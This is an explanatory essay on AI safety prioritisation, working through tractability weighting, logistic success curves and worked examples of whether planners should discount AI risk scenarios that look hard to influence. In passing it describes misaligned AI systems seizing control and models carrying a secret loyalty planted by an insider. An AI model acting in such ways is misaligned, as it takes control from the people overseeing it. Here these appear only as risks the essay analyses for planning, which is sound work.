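# Should AI Safety Work Set Aside Scenarios That Look Hard to Influence?

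## What does it mean to call a scenario hard to influence?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm. People in the field have limited time and money and disagree about which harms to expect, so they have to choose which possible futures to focus on as well as which projects to pursue. Many put less effort into futures that nobody seems able to change, even when those futures look likely and very bad. Whether they are right to do so depends a good deal on what "nobody seems able to change" means, and people use such phrases to mean several different things.

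Suppose a funder has ten million dollars to spend and is considering three possible bad futures. Two look fairly unlikely, and researchers have projects ready that would probably help. The third looks likely and terrible, and every proposal for addressing it seems far too small. Coefficient Giving's *Abundance & Growth*, a page on how this large philanthropic funder picks its programmes, calls the choice of cause the most important decision a philanthropist makes. A researcher deciding what to do with one career faces much the same choice.

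The third future has real counterparts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise. In late 2025, its panel of 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophe within five years, where catastrophe means, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With "pragmatic mitigations" in place, the panel expected only five to stay above 10%. Competitive racing between developers fell from 16.6% to below 10%, but the centralization of power remained above it. These figures are averaged opinions about a whole package of measures. The panel rated severity, vulnerability and responsibility, but not what one more grant would achieve.

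Three scenarios matter most for what follows.

Extreme power concentration is a state in which a very small group of people, using AI, makes all the important decisions about the future. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists seizures of power, runaway wealth and interference with what people can know as possible routes to it.

Gradual disempowerment is humanity's step-by-step loss of influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human work and judgement. According to 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, this could happen even if no AI system schemes against anyone, because competition rewards whoever hands more control to AI.

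Takeover by misaligned AI is the most familiar of the three. In this scenario, AI systems with goals that conflict with their makers' intentions seize control, and people cannot get it back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes between AI systems actively undermining human control and people passively giving it up. Gradual disempowerment is a case of the second.

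### Scenarios, causes and interventions

A scenario is a description of how the future could go, specific enough that someone can assign it a probability and a value. Engineers use the word in nearly the same way. NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022), for example, represents a risk as a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. A cause is a problem area that a funder uses to categorize its spending, such as global health or AI governance. An intervention is a particular piece of work, such as a law, an experiment or a security upgrade.

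People influence a scenario through specific interventions, so calling it hard is shorthand for a judgment about all the interventions they have thought of. This shorthand can mislead. 80,000 Hours concedes that the structural forces behind power concentration (AI replacing workers, feedback loops that give one developer a huge lead) may be too strong to stop, but it describes alignment audits and better internal security at AI companies as "quite tractable" in the same profile. An alignment audit examines an AI model for goals it should not have, including a secret loyalty planted by an insider. Such audits might work very well against a model that secretly serves one executive, but do nothing about a company that outgrows the rest of the economy. An intervention can be easy and still address only a small part of the scenario, and 80,000 Hours does not know how much of the problem all its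 proposals together would solve.

Whether a scenario looks hard to influence also depends on how broadly it is defined. 80,000 Hours warns in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. Malaria looks more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of that field. In the same way, "power concentration is hopeless" and "we can find secret loyalties" may both be true, so anyone who wants a particular verdict can get it by choosing how broadly to define the scenario.

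### What one more unit of effort does

Planners use expected value to compare interventions that may fail. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. By this method, a 10% chance of solving a whole problem counts the same as a certainty of solving a tenth of it. 80,000 Hours scores problems this way but grants that a risk-averse person would not treat the two as equal. Most projects aimed at hard scenarios will probably fail, but one of them can still have the highest expected value.

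The value that counts is an effort's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens with the effort and what would have happened without it. If another laboratory would have run the same experiment a month later, running it now only produces the result a month sooner.

Effort also has to be measured at the margin, in addition to what everyone else already spends. A reader's comment on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, an essay on how much problems differ in difficulty, uses the example of a COVID vaccine. When COVID emerged, nobody had yet spent anything on a vaccine for it. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have made no appreciable difference, since neither sum could pay for getting doses to billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have. A small donor could not influence the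 problem but a group of rich governments could, so a claim that a scenario is hard to influence needs to specify for whom and with what resources.

The usual way to put all this together is to break the good done by an extra unit of resources (a dollar, or a year of someone's work) into three factors. 80,000 Hours credits the first version of this framework to Coefficient Giving.

- Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem, per share of the problem solved.
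- Tractability is the share of the problem solved per proportional increase in resources. (80,000 Hours calls it "solvability" and measures it by what a doubling of direct effort would achieve.)
- Neglectedness is how large a proportional increase one more unit makes. It is greater when few resources are there already.

Written with their units, the factors cancel:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra unit}}=\frac{\text{good done}}{\%\ \text{solved}}\times\frac{\%\ \text{solved}}{\%\ \text{more resources}}\times\frac{\%\ \text{more resources}}{\text{extra unit}}$$

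In a hypothetical example, doubling the effort on each problem would solve 10% of problem A but only 1% of problem B.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Scale: good done per 1% solved | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Tractability: % solved per 1% more resources | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| People already at work | 100 | 50 |
| Neglectedness: % more resources per extra person | 1 | 2 |
| Good done per extra person | 1,000 | 2,000 |

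Problem B is ten times less tractable and still the better place for the next person, because it is larger and emptier. Put 500 people on it instead of 50 and the result falls to 200, well below A. (The table spreads the effect of a doubling evenly. If returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling solves the same share, the first percent or two do about 1.4 times as much as the table gives. That holds for both problems, so the comparison stands.)

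The split is bookkeeping, as readers of the tractability essay point out. Write $u(R)$ for the good that resources $R$ achieve and $U$ for the good of a complete solution. The marginal good is then

$$u'(R)=U\times\frac{R\,u'(R)}{U}\times\frac{1}{R}$$

and everything on the right except $u'(R)$ cancels. Nothing new comes in by splitting it up; the pieces are just easier to estimate than the whole. Tractability is usually the hardest piece, in the view of 80,000 Hours, because scoring it takes a forecast where the other factors often allow a measurement. (It also seems to vary less between problems than scale does.)

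Multiplying tractability by neglectedness gives the share of the problem that one extra person solves. For a scenario that ends either well or badly, solving a share of the problem means cutting the chance of the bad ending by that share. The scenario's movability is the resulting change in the probability of a good ending per extra unit of effort. For example, one extra person on problem A solves 0.1% of it. If the chance of the bad ending is 30%, that person raises the chance of a good ending by 0.03 percentage points.

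A planner should use "hard to influence" to mean low movability. People often use it to mean low tractability, but a problem that resists effort can still be quite movable if almost nobody is working on it. Ageing is a real example of a neglected problem that may resist effort. 80,000 Hours attributes almost two thirds of the world's ill health to ageing in some way, and only a tiny number of institutes work on preventing its causes. Many scientists also believe it is very hard to solve. The organisation counts that as a major reason against working on ageing now, but says the problem's other advantages could make up for it.

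The international risk-management standard ISO 31000, as Saeri and colleagues describe it, instead advises ranking risks by likelihood-weighted impact and allocating effort in proportion to expected harm. This rule doesn't account for tractability, so a funder who followed it would put the largest share of the ten million into the likely, terrible future, regardless of how much the proposed work could help.

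### Four reasons for calling a scenario hard

A scenario can be hard to influence because its outcome is nearly fixed. Suppose AI systems that improve AI systems leave a single developer with exclusive access to overwhelmingly capable machines. What happens next would then arguably be at that developer's sole discretion, as 80,000 Hours puts it, and outsiders' efforts would make little difference. A fixed outcome can also be good. Some people expect advanced AI to help humanity avoid gradual disempowerment, provided that we survive the other dangers, and on that view extra work to prevent it would be wasted. The default odds, meaning the chance of a good outcome if no extra effort is made, don't show whether an outcome is fixed. For example, an infection may be almost certain to kill if untreated, yet easy to cure.

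A scenario may also seem hard to influence because nobody knows a method for doing so. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who recalled that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity while he was there, even though success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize: "They are not important problems because we do not have an attack." 80,000 Hours says something similar about gradual disempowerment. It finds the best interventions unclear and mainly suggests more research. A missing method and a fixed outcome look the same to a funder, who receives no convincing proposals in either case. But a missing method is a gap in current knowledge, which a good idea can quickly fill.

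Most of those who could gain from extreme power concentration are already powerful, and they might resist by opposing safeguards, hiding what they are doing, or removing protections that others have put in place. 80,000 Hours counters that nearly everyone, including most of today's powerful people, stands to lose if a rival wins. Opponents also react to efforts against them, unlike diseases or laws of physics. A loud campaign against power grabs could motivate the people it targets or give them ideas, so movability can be negative, meaning that extra effort makes the good outcome less likely.

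A scenario can also be hard to influence because there is too little time. A known method with no serious opponents is still useless if it takes ten years and the crisis comes in three. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* makes a milder version of this point about takeover by misaligned AI, saying that the window for developing effective safeguards may be narrow. Judging this kind of difficulty requires a forecast, so two planners who disagree only about the speed of AI progress will disagree about it. The difficulty can also change over time, and a scenario that can be influenced this year may be too hard to influence later.

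A scenario can be hard to influence for several of these reasons at once, and addressing one may not help with the others. For example, research may find a method, but it won't make an opponent less resistant.

### What "ignore" can mean

The advice to ignore a hard scenario is just as vague. It may mean doing no direct work to change the outcome, or no research into whether and how the outcome could change. It may also mean not monitoring for signs that the scenario is under way or has become easier to affect, or not writing a contingency plan in case it happens. These activities differ enormously in cost, so a funder that considers prevention hopeless even with ten million dollars could still pay one analyst to monitor the scenario.

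NASA keeps most of these decisions apart. Its managers must give each risk one disposition: accept, mitigate, close, watch or research. If none fits, they pass the decision up to the next level. Even to accept a risk, a manager must record the rationale and assumptions and set an interval for reviewing them. A risk on watch needs triggering events, dates or other markers that someone will track. This system fits AI safety imperfectly, because NASA files contingency planning under mitigation and allows only one disposition per risk, whereas a funder could drop prevention and keep the contingency plan. A private funder also has no higher level to pass a decision to, though it can try to interest a government.

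People who advise on AI risk take positions between full effort and none. On power concentration, 80,000 Hours recommends that most people keep the risk in mind and that only those well placed to work on it directly do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control as unusually ambiguous, but still warns that managing it could take substantial advance preparation. Preparation here means work done before a crisis that makes it possible to respond to it or recover from it. A planner can think this work worthwhile while doubting that anyone can prevent the crisis.

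## Why give less weight to scenarios that are hard to influence?

The argument for putting less effort into scenarios that are hard to influence uses the same expected-value reasoning that funders use to compare grants. It has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Effort is limited, and most of what a planner spends on one scenario is lost to the others.
2. A planner should spend the next unit of effort wherever it does the most expected good.
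3. The expected good of a unit spent on a scenario is the scenario's probability, times its stakes (how much better the good ending is than the bad one), times its movability.
4. Some scenarios have far lower movability than others.
5. Planners can tell roughly which ones those are.

Conclusion: a planner should give a scenario with low movability less effort than its probability and stakes alone would justify.

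This is tractability weighting. If $P_i$ is the probability of scenario $i$, $S_i$ its stakes and $M_i$ its movability, the expected good of one more unit is

$$E_i = P_i \times S_i \times M_i$$

The premise that effort on one scenario doesn't help with the others is only partly true. A better way of detecting deception in AI models, for instance, might help in several scenarios at once. For work like that, the planner adds up the products for all the scenarios where it would help. The premise that planners can recognise low movability is an empirical claim about human judgment, so algebra can't establish it. But the first question is why movability would vary so much that it can outweigh large differences in probability.

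### The logistic success curve

*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* is a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, published in November 2017 by MIRI, the AI alignment institute where he was a senior research fellow. Amber has invested in a drone startup whose boss has no interest in security. She argues that raising the chance of a secure system from 0% to 10% would still be very valuable. Coral, a security professional, answers that effort multiplies a project's odds of success rather than adding percentage points to its chances. Some tactful advice might improve this project's odds fivefold, from 1,000,000:1 against to 200,000:1 against, but its chance of success would still round to 0.0%. Coral would rather look for a project with a 15% chance, where it could make sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%.

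The arithmetic supports Coral. Multiplying the odds of the 15% project by five raises its chance to about 47%, a gain of 32 percentage points. The same fivefold improvement raises the drone project's chance by 0.0004 points. The startup would need more than seven fivefold improvements in a row to reach Amber's 10%.

Odds in this strict sense are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, whereas default odds, despite the name, are a plain probability. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so effort that multiplies the odds by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. According to the blog post *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021), the log-odds scale "stretches out" probabilities near zero and one. On this scale, 0.1% is as far from 1% as 50% is from 91%.

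Write $p$ for the chance of success and $L$ for the log-odds:

$$L=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\qquad\text{and so}\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}$$

The second formula describes the logistic curve, an S-shape that is nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. Its slope is

$$\frac{dp}{dL}=\frac{e^{-L}}{(1+e^{-L})^2}=p(1-p)$$

If one unit of effort adds a small amount $a$ to the log-odds, it therefore raises the chance of success by about

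$$\Delta p\approx a\,p(1-p)$$

This is the scenario's movability. It is largest at $p=0.5$, where it equals $0.25a$. At $p=0.01$ or $p=0.99$ it is $0.0099a$, about 25 times smaller.

The two ends of the curve are flat for different reasons. The factor $1-p$ is how much of the problem remains, and $ap$ is the share of it that one unit of effort solves. When success is nearly certain, little of the problem remains, so more effort adds little even though it works very well. Effort also adds little when success is nearly impossible, because it solves hardly any of the problem, almost all of which remains.

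In one model where a unit of effort adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of success, a project succeeds if the quality of its work exceeds some threshold $T$. Nobody knows in advance how good the work will be, so we treat its quality as random, with mean $m$ and a logistic distribution of spread $s$ (a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one). The log-odds of success are then $(m-T)/s$, and effort that raises $m$ by $\delta$ adds $\delta/s$ to the log-odds, whatever $T$ is. Two researchers who disagree completely about how hard alignment is can therefore agree on how much a particular result adds to the log-odds and still disagree about whether that matters.

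The logistic shape is an assumption, though, and Coral says only that such a curve is "often" there. At $p=0.01$, movability is about 4% of its peak with the logistic curve, 7% with a normal distribution of quality, and 0.1% with a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. Movability peaks in the middle in all three cases, so the general lesson still holds, but the size of the discount for a hopeless scenario depends heavily on which curve is chosen, and nobody has good data for choosing.

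None of these curves allows for effort that backfires. If opponents react to a campaign, $a$ may be negative, and effort would then do the most harm in scenarios at the steepest part of the curve.

### An example with three scenarios

Suppose a planner thinks the future will follow one of three scenarios, but doesn't know which. In the easy scenario, things will almost certainly go well without extra effort. In the effortful one, they could go either way. In the hopeless one, they will almost certainly go badly. Suppose also that the stakes are equal in all three, and that one unit of effort aimed at any scenario adds $a=0.1$ to the log-odds of things going well in it.

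| | Easy | Effortful | Hopeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the scenario | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Default odds of a good ending | 98% | 50% | 1% |
| Gain from one unit, if the scenario is real (percentage points) | 0.196 | 2.5 | 0.099 |
| Gain times probability of the scenario (percentage points) | 0.059 | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| Share of the available influence | 10% | 82% | 8% |

The effortful scenario is the least likely of the three and has about 82% of the influence. The hopeless scenario is as likely as the other two together and has about 8%. (Working out the shifts exactly, without the $p(1-p)$ approximation, gives 9%, 82% and 9%.)

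Ranking scenarios by expected harm would reverse this order. In the example, the overall chance of a bad ending is about 60%, and 82% of that chance comes from the hopeless scenario, against 17% from the effortful one. A planner who allocated money in proportion to expected harm would therefore spend most of it on the hopeless scenario, where it does the least good.

The result doesn't depend on exact probabilities. The effortful scenario is 25 times as movable as the hopeless one, so the planner could be wrong by a factor of three about their relative probability and the order would stay the same. The default odds matter more, because if the hopeless scenario had a 10% chance of ending well, its movability would be nine times as high.

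### Stakes, neglect and the size of the budget

In the example, the stakes were equal and effort had the same effect in every scenario, but real scenarios may differ in both respects. A unit of effort aimed at the effortful scenario did about ten times as much expected good as one aimed at the hopeless scenario. Anything that multiplies the value of work on the hopeless scenario by more than ten would therefore reverse the ranking.

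Higher stakes alone could make up for a scenario being harder to influence. If a bad outcome would be permanent in that scenario, but people would recover within decades from a bad outcome in the easier one, the stakes could plausibly be ten times higher.

Neglect could also make the hopeless scenario the better one to work on. Suppose that each doubling of the workforce adds the same amount to a scenario's log-odds. One extra person then adds an amount inversely proportional to the number already there. If 1,000 people work on the effortful scenario and 50 on the hopeless one, a newcomer shifts the log-odds of the hopeless scenario 20 times as far, which makes that person about twice as useful there. Smaller differences can also combine to favor the hopeless scenario. If it has three times the stakes and a quarter as many people, the combined factor is twelve, which is just enough.

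Which scenario is the better choice also depends on the size of the budget. Below $p=0.5$ the logistic curve gets steeper as the chance of success rises, so each unit of effort makes the next one more productive. Above $p=0.5$ the reverse holds. Suppose the planner in the example can spend 46 units, and each still adds 0.1 to the log-odds. Spending them all on the effortful scenario raises its chance of a good ending from 50% to 99%, while spending them all on the hopeless scenario raises its chance from 1% to 50%. The gain is 49 points either way, but the hopeless scenario is two and a half times as likely, so it is the better choice, as it is for any budget above about 32 units.

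The argument is strongest for a small actor deciding where to put a little more effort, and it may support the opposite conclusion for a government. That opposite conclusion assumes that the thirtieth unit of effort shifts the log-odds as much as the first, which is optimistic because the best ideas and people usually come first. Still, if everyone reasons as a small actor, a group large enough to change the outcome in the hopeless scenario may never form.

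### How people use the argument

The clearest recent statement of tractability weighting for AI comes from an unlikely place. *Different senses of alignment by default* is a post that LessWrong, a forum for discussion of AI and rationality, rejected automatically under its ban on writing assisted by language models. It has no standing as research, but it makes the reasoning unusually explicit. It arranges opinions about the difficulty of alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend) in five steps:

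- Strong alignment by default: advanced intelligence brings good behaviour with it.
- Semi-weak alignment by default: ordinary market incentives keep dangerously misaligned systems from being deployed.
- Weak alignment by default: market incentives suffice once normal safety concern among staff, existing social norms and default policy responses join them.
- Tractable alignment: the defaults fail, but targeted research, feasible policy and unusual (though realistic) concern inside AI companies can avert catastrophe.
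- Intractable alignment: catastrophe is likely unless governments radically curtail AI development.

The post calls scenarios in which human choices make the greatest marginal difference "affectable worlds", and ranks the world where alignment is tractable as the most affectable. In worlds where alignment comes by default, extra effort is wasted or adds little. In the world where alignment is intractable, the remaining remedy is to slow or stop AI development, which the author also considers relatively intractable because countries would have to coordinate and enforce it. The author puts the probability of the tractable world a bit below 50%, but argues that this world may still dominate the calculation, which multiplies each world's probability by the value of an intervention there and by its tractability.

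This argument is the three-scenario example with more steps, and the example makes its weakness easy to see. The post defines the tractable world as the one where special effort is likely to work, so effort works best there almost by definition. The substantive claims are that such a world is reasonably likely and that the usual projects would succeed in it. It would also be a mistake to judge the intractable world by its least promising remedy. Technical research might be hopeless there while an international agreement had a fair chance, and the two would then be at different points on the curve.

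Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applied similar reasoning to how AI might arrive. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is a long interview with him. In the question-and-answer thread that followed, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a reader asked what his doubts about the classic arguments implied for priorities, since some people thought they had more leverage over sudden scenarios. Garfinkel replied that the more gradual progress is, the more important political instability and "bad attractor states" (roughly, bad conditions that the world settles into) become relative to failures of alignment. But he thought alignment was probably more tractable, because some amount of research, even if very large, would probably solve it. Avoiding certain bad attractor states might instead take international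 institutions far stronger than any that have existed, and no amount of insight may be enough to build those.

Garfinkel therefore found it at least plausible that researchers should ultimately focus on "brain-in-a-box-ish" scenarios, in which a single very capable system appears suddenly, even if these are fairly unlikely. But he expected some of the work to help in other scenarios too, and he had a "not-fully-worked-out discomfort" with the idea. He felt comfortable recommending only that more effort go into assessing the tractability of different ways to influence the outcome. His hesitation seems right, since he was comparing two guesses about how much the outcome could be influenced. Nobody had solved alignment or built the institutions, and the whole argument depends on the difference between "very large" and "never enough".

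Another participant in the thread doubted that probabilities matter much for such decisions. That commenter guessed that tripling everyone's credence in a sudden arrival should change what people do by no more than about 10%, once they consider tractability, neglectedness, personal fit and work that is useful either way. Garfinkel was more hopeful that it would change how much attention AI risk gets and which risks researchers study. Both could be right, because a factor of three easily reverses a close ranking but rarely reverses one in which the options differ by a factor of ten or more.

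The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies how to reduce suffering, hosts an older analysis on its blog that considers difficulty for a different purpose, choosing between kinds of work. *Strategic implications of AI scenarios* asks whether people should do technical safety work or something else, such as policy or spreading altruistic values. Its answer depends on whether controlling a superintelligent system is the central problem, how much technical work others will do anyway, and how clearly anyone can foresee what AI will look like.

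If AI arrives soon and unexpectedly, safety research will be more neglected and each contribution will matter more. This neglect effect, described in the example, can make a short timeline the better one to plan for even if a long timeline is more likely. If AI instead develops gradually and resembles an economy more than a single agent, there will be no unified agent to control. According to the post, technical development would probably be harder to influence in that case, as industrialisation arguably was. Companies and governments would also have time to invest heavily in safety themselves, so a small group could add less.

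The CLR post considers the gradual, economy-like future likelier, but doesn't conclude that people should set it aside and prepare for a sudden one. It is "mildly sceptical" of technical work on control but keeps it as a viable option, and suggests that policy or values work might be more promising where others will supply the technical research. CLR thus treats the difficulty of influencing a scenario as a reason to change the kind of work, while Garfinkel considered treating it as a reason to focus on a different scenario. Changing the kind of work should come first, because a planner who looks only at technical projects will underestimate how much people can influence scenarios whose main obstacles are political.

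### Less effort is not the same as none

Tractability weighting supports giving a hopeless scenario less effort, but how much less depends on whether returns diminish, which the shares in the example don't settle. If every unit of effort has the same effect as the one before, a small funder should put everything into the effortful scenario, because the next dollar always does the most good there. The 8% share of the influence translates into a share of the budget only if returns diminish.

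Suppose returns diminish so that each doubling of spending adds the same small amount to a scenario's log-odds, and suppose nobody else is spending. The marginal value of a dollar in scenario $i$ is then proportional to $P_iS_i\,p_i(1-p_i)/R_i$, where $R_i$ is the money already there. A planner gets the most from a budget by making these values equal, which means setting each $R_i$ in proportion to $P_iS_i\,p_i(1-p_i)$. A funder with $10 million would put about $8.2 million into the effortful scenario, $1 million into the easy one and $800,000 into the hopeless one. With returns like these, every scenario gets some money, because the first dollar spent on it is extremely productive. This doesn't hold for problems like the COVID vaccine, where a small sum achieves nothing. If the hopeless scenario is like that, the $800,000 might be wasted.

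How much to discount a scenario that is hard to influence also depends on how easy the alternatives are to influence. Someone who thinks every scenario is hopeless has no better place to direct their effort, so the difficulty of influencing them is no reason to stop. They may still find it hard to carry on. Yudkowsky later suggested, partly in jest, that people who see almost no hope should measure their progress in log-odds of survival. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* quotes his explanation that it is hard to feel motivated about doubling a chance from 0% to 0%.

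Log-odds are a good measure of progress but a bad measure of value. For example, a coin toss between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of survival gives a 0.55% chance overall, so anyone who wants to survive should prefer it to a fixed 0.5% chance. But the coin toss has lower average log-odds (about −5.8 against −5.3), so someone who maximised log-odds would turn it down. A planner can use log-odds to estimate a project's effect, but has to convert the result back into probability before comparing scenarios.

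In practice, people who accept the argument tend to reserve some resources for the scenarios it ranks low. *Senses of Alignment By Default*, another version of the post on affectable worlds, recommends a portfolio in which most resources go to work that matters in the tractable world, such as technical research and feasible regulation. A smaller part maintains the capacity for more drastic measures in case the world proves more hostile, including monitoring, control over computing power and the groundwork for international coordination. The post also recommends policies that do no harm if the world turns out to be more benign. Those hedges make sense only if the planner still gives the hostile world some probability, rather than conditioning on impact and planning as if the tractable world were certain.

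## What goes wrong when planners assume the favourable case?

Conditioning on impact means choosing the plan that would be best in the scenario where effort matters, on the reasonable grounds that effort makes no difference in the easy and hopeless ones. Tractability weighting starts from the same observation but keeps the probability of each scenario in the calculation. The two methods often lead to the same plan, but they can also lead to very different ones.

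Card players call conditioning on impact "playing to your outs". An out is a draw that would still let a losing player win. Jeffrey Ladish took the idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering and applied it to AI risk in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. A player who is far behind will almost always lose if they try to limit the damage, so they should work out which draws could still save the game, however unlikely, and play as though one of them is coming.

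This makes sense in a card game, because a player who doesn't draw the out loses either way. More generally, let $\Delta_i$ be the amount by which a plan raises the chance of a good ending if scenario $i$ is real. The plan's expected good is

$$\sum_i P_i \times S_i \times \Delta_i$$

If every plan has $\Delta_i=0$ in all scenarios but one, the planner can rank the plans by their effects in that one. That scenario's probability multiplies every plan's score equally, so it can't change the order.

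Plans to reduce AI risk usually affect more than one scenario. In the earlier example, the easy scenario has a 30% chance, the effortful one 20% and the hopeless one 50%, with equal stakes in all three. Suppose an emergency law would raise the chance of a good ending by 5 points in the effortful scenario, but lower it by 3 points in the easy one by disrupting arrangements that would have worked. A research programme would add 3 points in the effortful scenario and have no effect in the others. A planner who conditions on impact considers only the effortful scenario, and so picks the law. But across all three scenarios, the law's expected gain is only 0.1 points (0.2 × 5 − 0.3 × 3), compared with 0.6 for the research.

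Conditioning on impact also obscures what people give up by following a plan. Suppose a card player values a win at $100 and going home early at $1. They should resign once their chance of winning falls below 1%, but they never will if they always assume the winning card is coming. Someone giving up a career, savings or health for a project that could save the world faces the same problem. They can rank versions of the project by assuming that it can succeed, but they need the actual odds to decide whether it is worth the sacrifice.

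### Weighting a range of outcomes

Few real uncertainties divide neatly into easy, effortful and hopeless scenarios. Public appetite for AI regulation, for example, could lie anywhere on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose low scores are likelier, with the probability density falling in a straight line from its highest value at 0 to nothing at 10. Suppose also that the chance of getting adequate regulation rises with appetite $x$ along a logistic curve:

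$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-5)/1.5}}$$

At 0, any law that passes will probably be too weak, and the chance of adequate regulation is about 3%. At 10 it is about 97%, because legislators will probably do enough without extra help. Effort has the largest effect at 5, where the curve is steepest. Multiplying the slope by the probability density gives the influence available at each score:

$$I(x)\propto(10-x)\,p(x)\,[1-p(x)]$$

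This product peaks at about 4.2 rather than 5, because lower scores are likelier.

| Appetite for regulation | Probability | Share of influence if all scores were equally likely | Share of influence after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 64% | 33% | 49% |
| 4 to 6 | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| 6 to 10 | 16% | 33% | 17% |

(Rounding takes two of the columns slightly above 100%.)

A planner who prepared only for scores between 4 and 6, which have a 20% chance of occurring, would miss almost two-thirds of the available influence. The two ends of the scale are equally tractable, but when weighted by probability, the low end has almost three times as much influence as the high end, so the planner should prepare for an indifferent public before an enthusiastic one.

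How far a planner can safely narrow their focus depends on how steep the curve is. With a scale of 0.6 in the formula instead of 1.5, the peak moves to about 4.9 and about 68% of the influence falls between 4 and 6, so preparing only for the middle would lose much less. Nobody has measured this curve for AI regulation, so planners have reason to prepare for more than the favourite scenario.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts real plans along a similar scale, by how much political will they require. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and gives safety researchers about ten years. Under Plan C, the leading AI company uses a lead of two to nine months to work on the problem, and under Plan D a small team inside a company works with little support. Under Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. He estimates that the risk of AI takeover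 rises from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. He nevertheless concludes that people should work mainly on Plans C and D, which assume much less political will than he would presumably like.

Describing a favourable case in detail is fine as long as readers can tell that it is one. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes a future in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls its plan "a recommendation, not a prediction", and considers it plausible enough to aim for. A funder who likes the plan still has to estimate how likely the two governments are to act this way before deciding how much to spend on it.

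The same separation helps with planning for different AI timelines. *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* (2026), a rough note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates the "leverage" of each timeline, meaning the good that effort would do if that timeline were real, and leaves readers to supply the probabilities. The usual argument for focusing on short timelines is that they are neglected and carry a higher risk of takeover. But Forethought estimates that a future without takeover would be 30–50% more valuable on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one, mainly because fast progress makes extreme power concentration more likely.

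At the top of that range, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline would need to cut it by more than 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline to do more good there. If they also thought 2035 was twice as likely as 2027, they would need to cut it by more than three points. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately have more leverage on the short timeline, and that funders have more on the medium one because there is time to spend large sums well. To plan on this basis, both groups would still need to estimate how likely each timeline is.

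### Convenient assumptions multiply

People who condition on impact rarely stop at one assumption. Suppose a plan will work only if four independent assumptions hold, and each has a 50% chance of being true. The chance that all four are true is

$$0.5^4=0.0625$$

or about 6%. A planner who accepted them one at a time may not notice, because no single step looked worse than a coin toss. (If the assumptions tend to be true together, the figure is higher, up to 50% if they all stand or fall as one.)

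Yudkowsky warns against assuming the favourable case in his dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. When Amber realises how poor her drone project's prospects are, she suggests assuming that everything Coral has told her is false, since she can probably succeed only if it is. Coral can just about imagine someone doing this once in a lifetime, but calls doing it more than once "sheer madness", because the unlikely assumptions would pile up until the world Amber was planning for had effectively zero probability. Coral thinks people make their best plans by facing how bad the situation is.

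People may also overrate an assumption because their plan needs it. In *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* (2024), the LessWrong writer Raemon describes an exercise with the puzzle game Baba Is You. Three junior alignment researchers had to plan a whole level before making a move, and put a probability on each step. Each of them decided that the level was impossible unless some doubtful assumption held, and then gave that assumption about a 70% chance. When it turned out to be false, they found another and again said about 70%. They made nine such predictions, including one at 60%, and all were wrong. If those probabilities had been accurate and the predictions independent, all nine would have been wrong about once in 38,000 attempts.

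This is an anecdote about three people and a game whose puzzles are meant to be counterintuitive. A later group that included more experienced people did better, and one of them solved the level at the first attempt. But the participants said their reasoning aloud, so Raemon could hear them go from "the plan needs this" to "this is probably true". Such errors compound when a plan needs several assumptions to hold. If a planner gives each of four independent assumptions a 70% chance, the plan seems to have a 24% chance, but if the true figure for each is 30%, it has less than a 1% chance.

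Published safety plans also depend on several assumptions all holding. Michael Dickens, in *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* (2026), lists eight conditions that must all hold for Google's April 2025 safety plan to work, and says there are many more. He considers Google's plan the best he knows of from any leading AI company. If the eight conditions were independent and each had a 90% chance of holding, the chance of all eight holding would be 43%. At 80% each, it would be 17%.

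Dickens recommends pursuing several routes that depend on different conditions. If three independent conditions each have a 50% chance of holding, a plan that needs all three has a 12.5% chance of getting them, but there is an 87.5% chance that at least one holds. Google's plan partly follows this approach, since it aims to give its models safe goals and also to limit the harm they could do if that fails. However, pursuing several routes leaves less money and attention for each, and a route can fail even when its condition holds.

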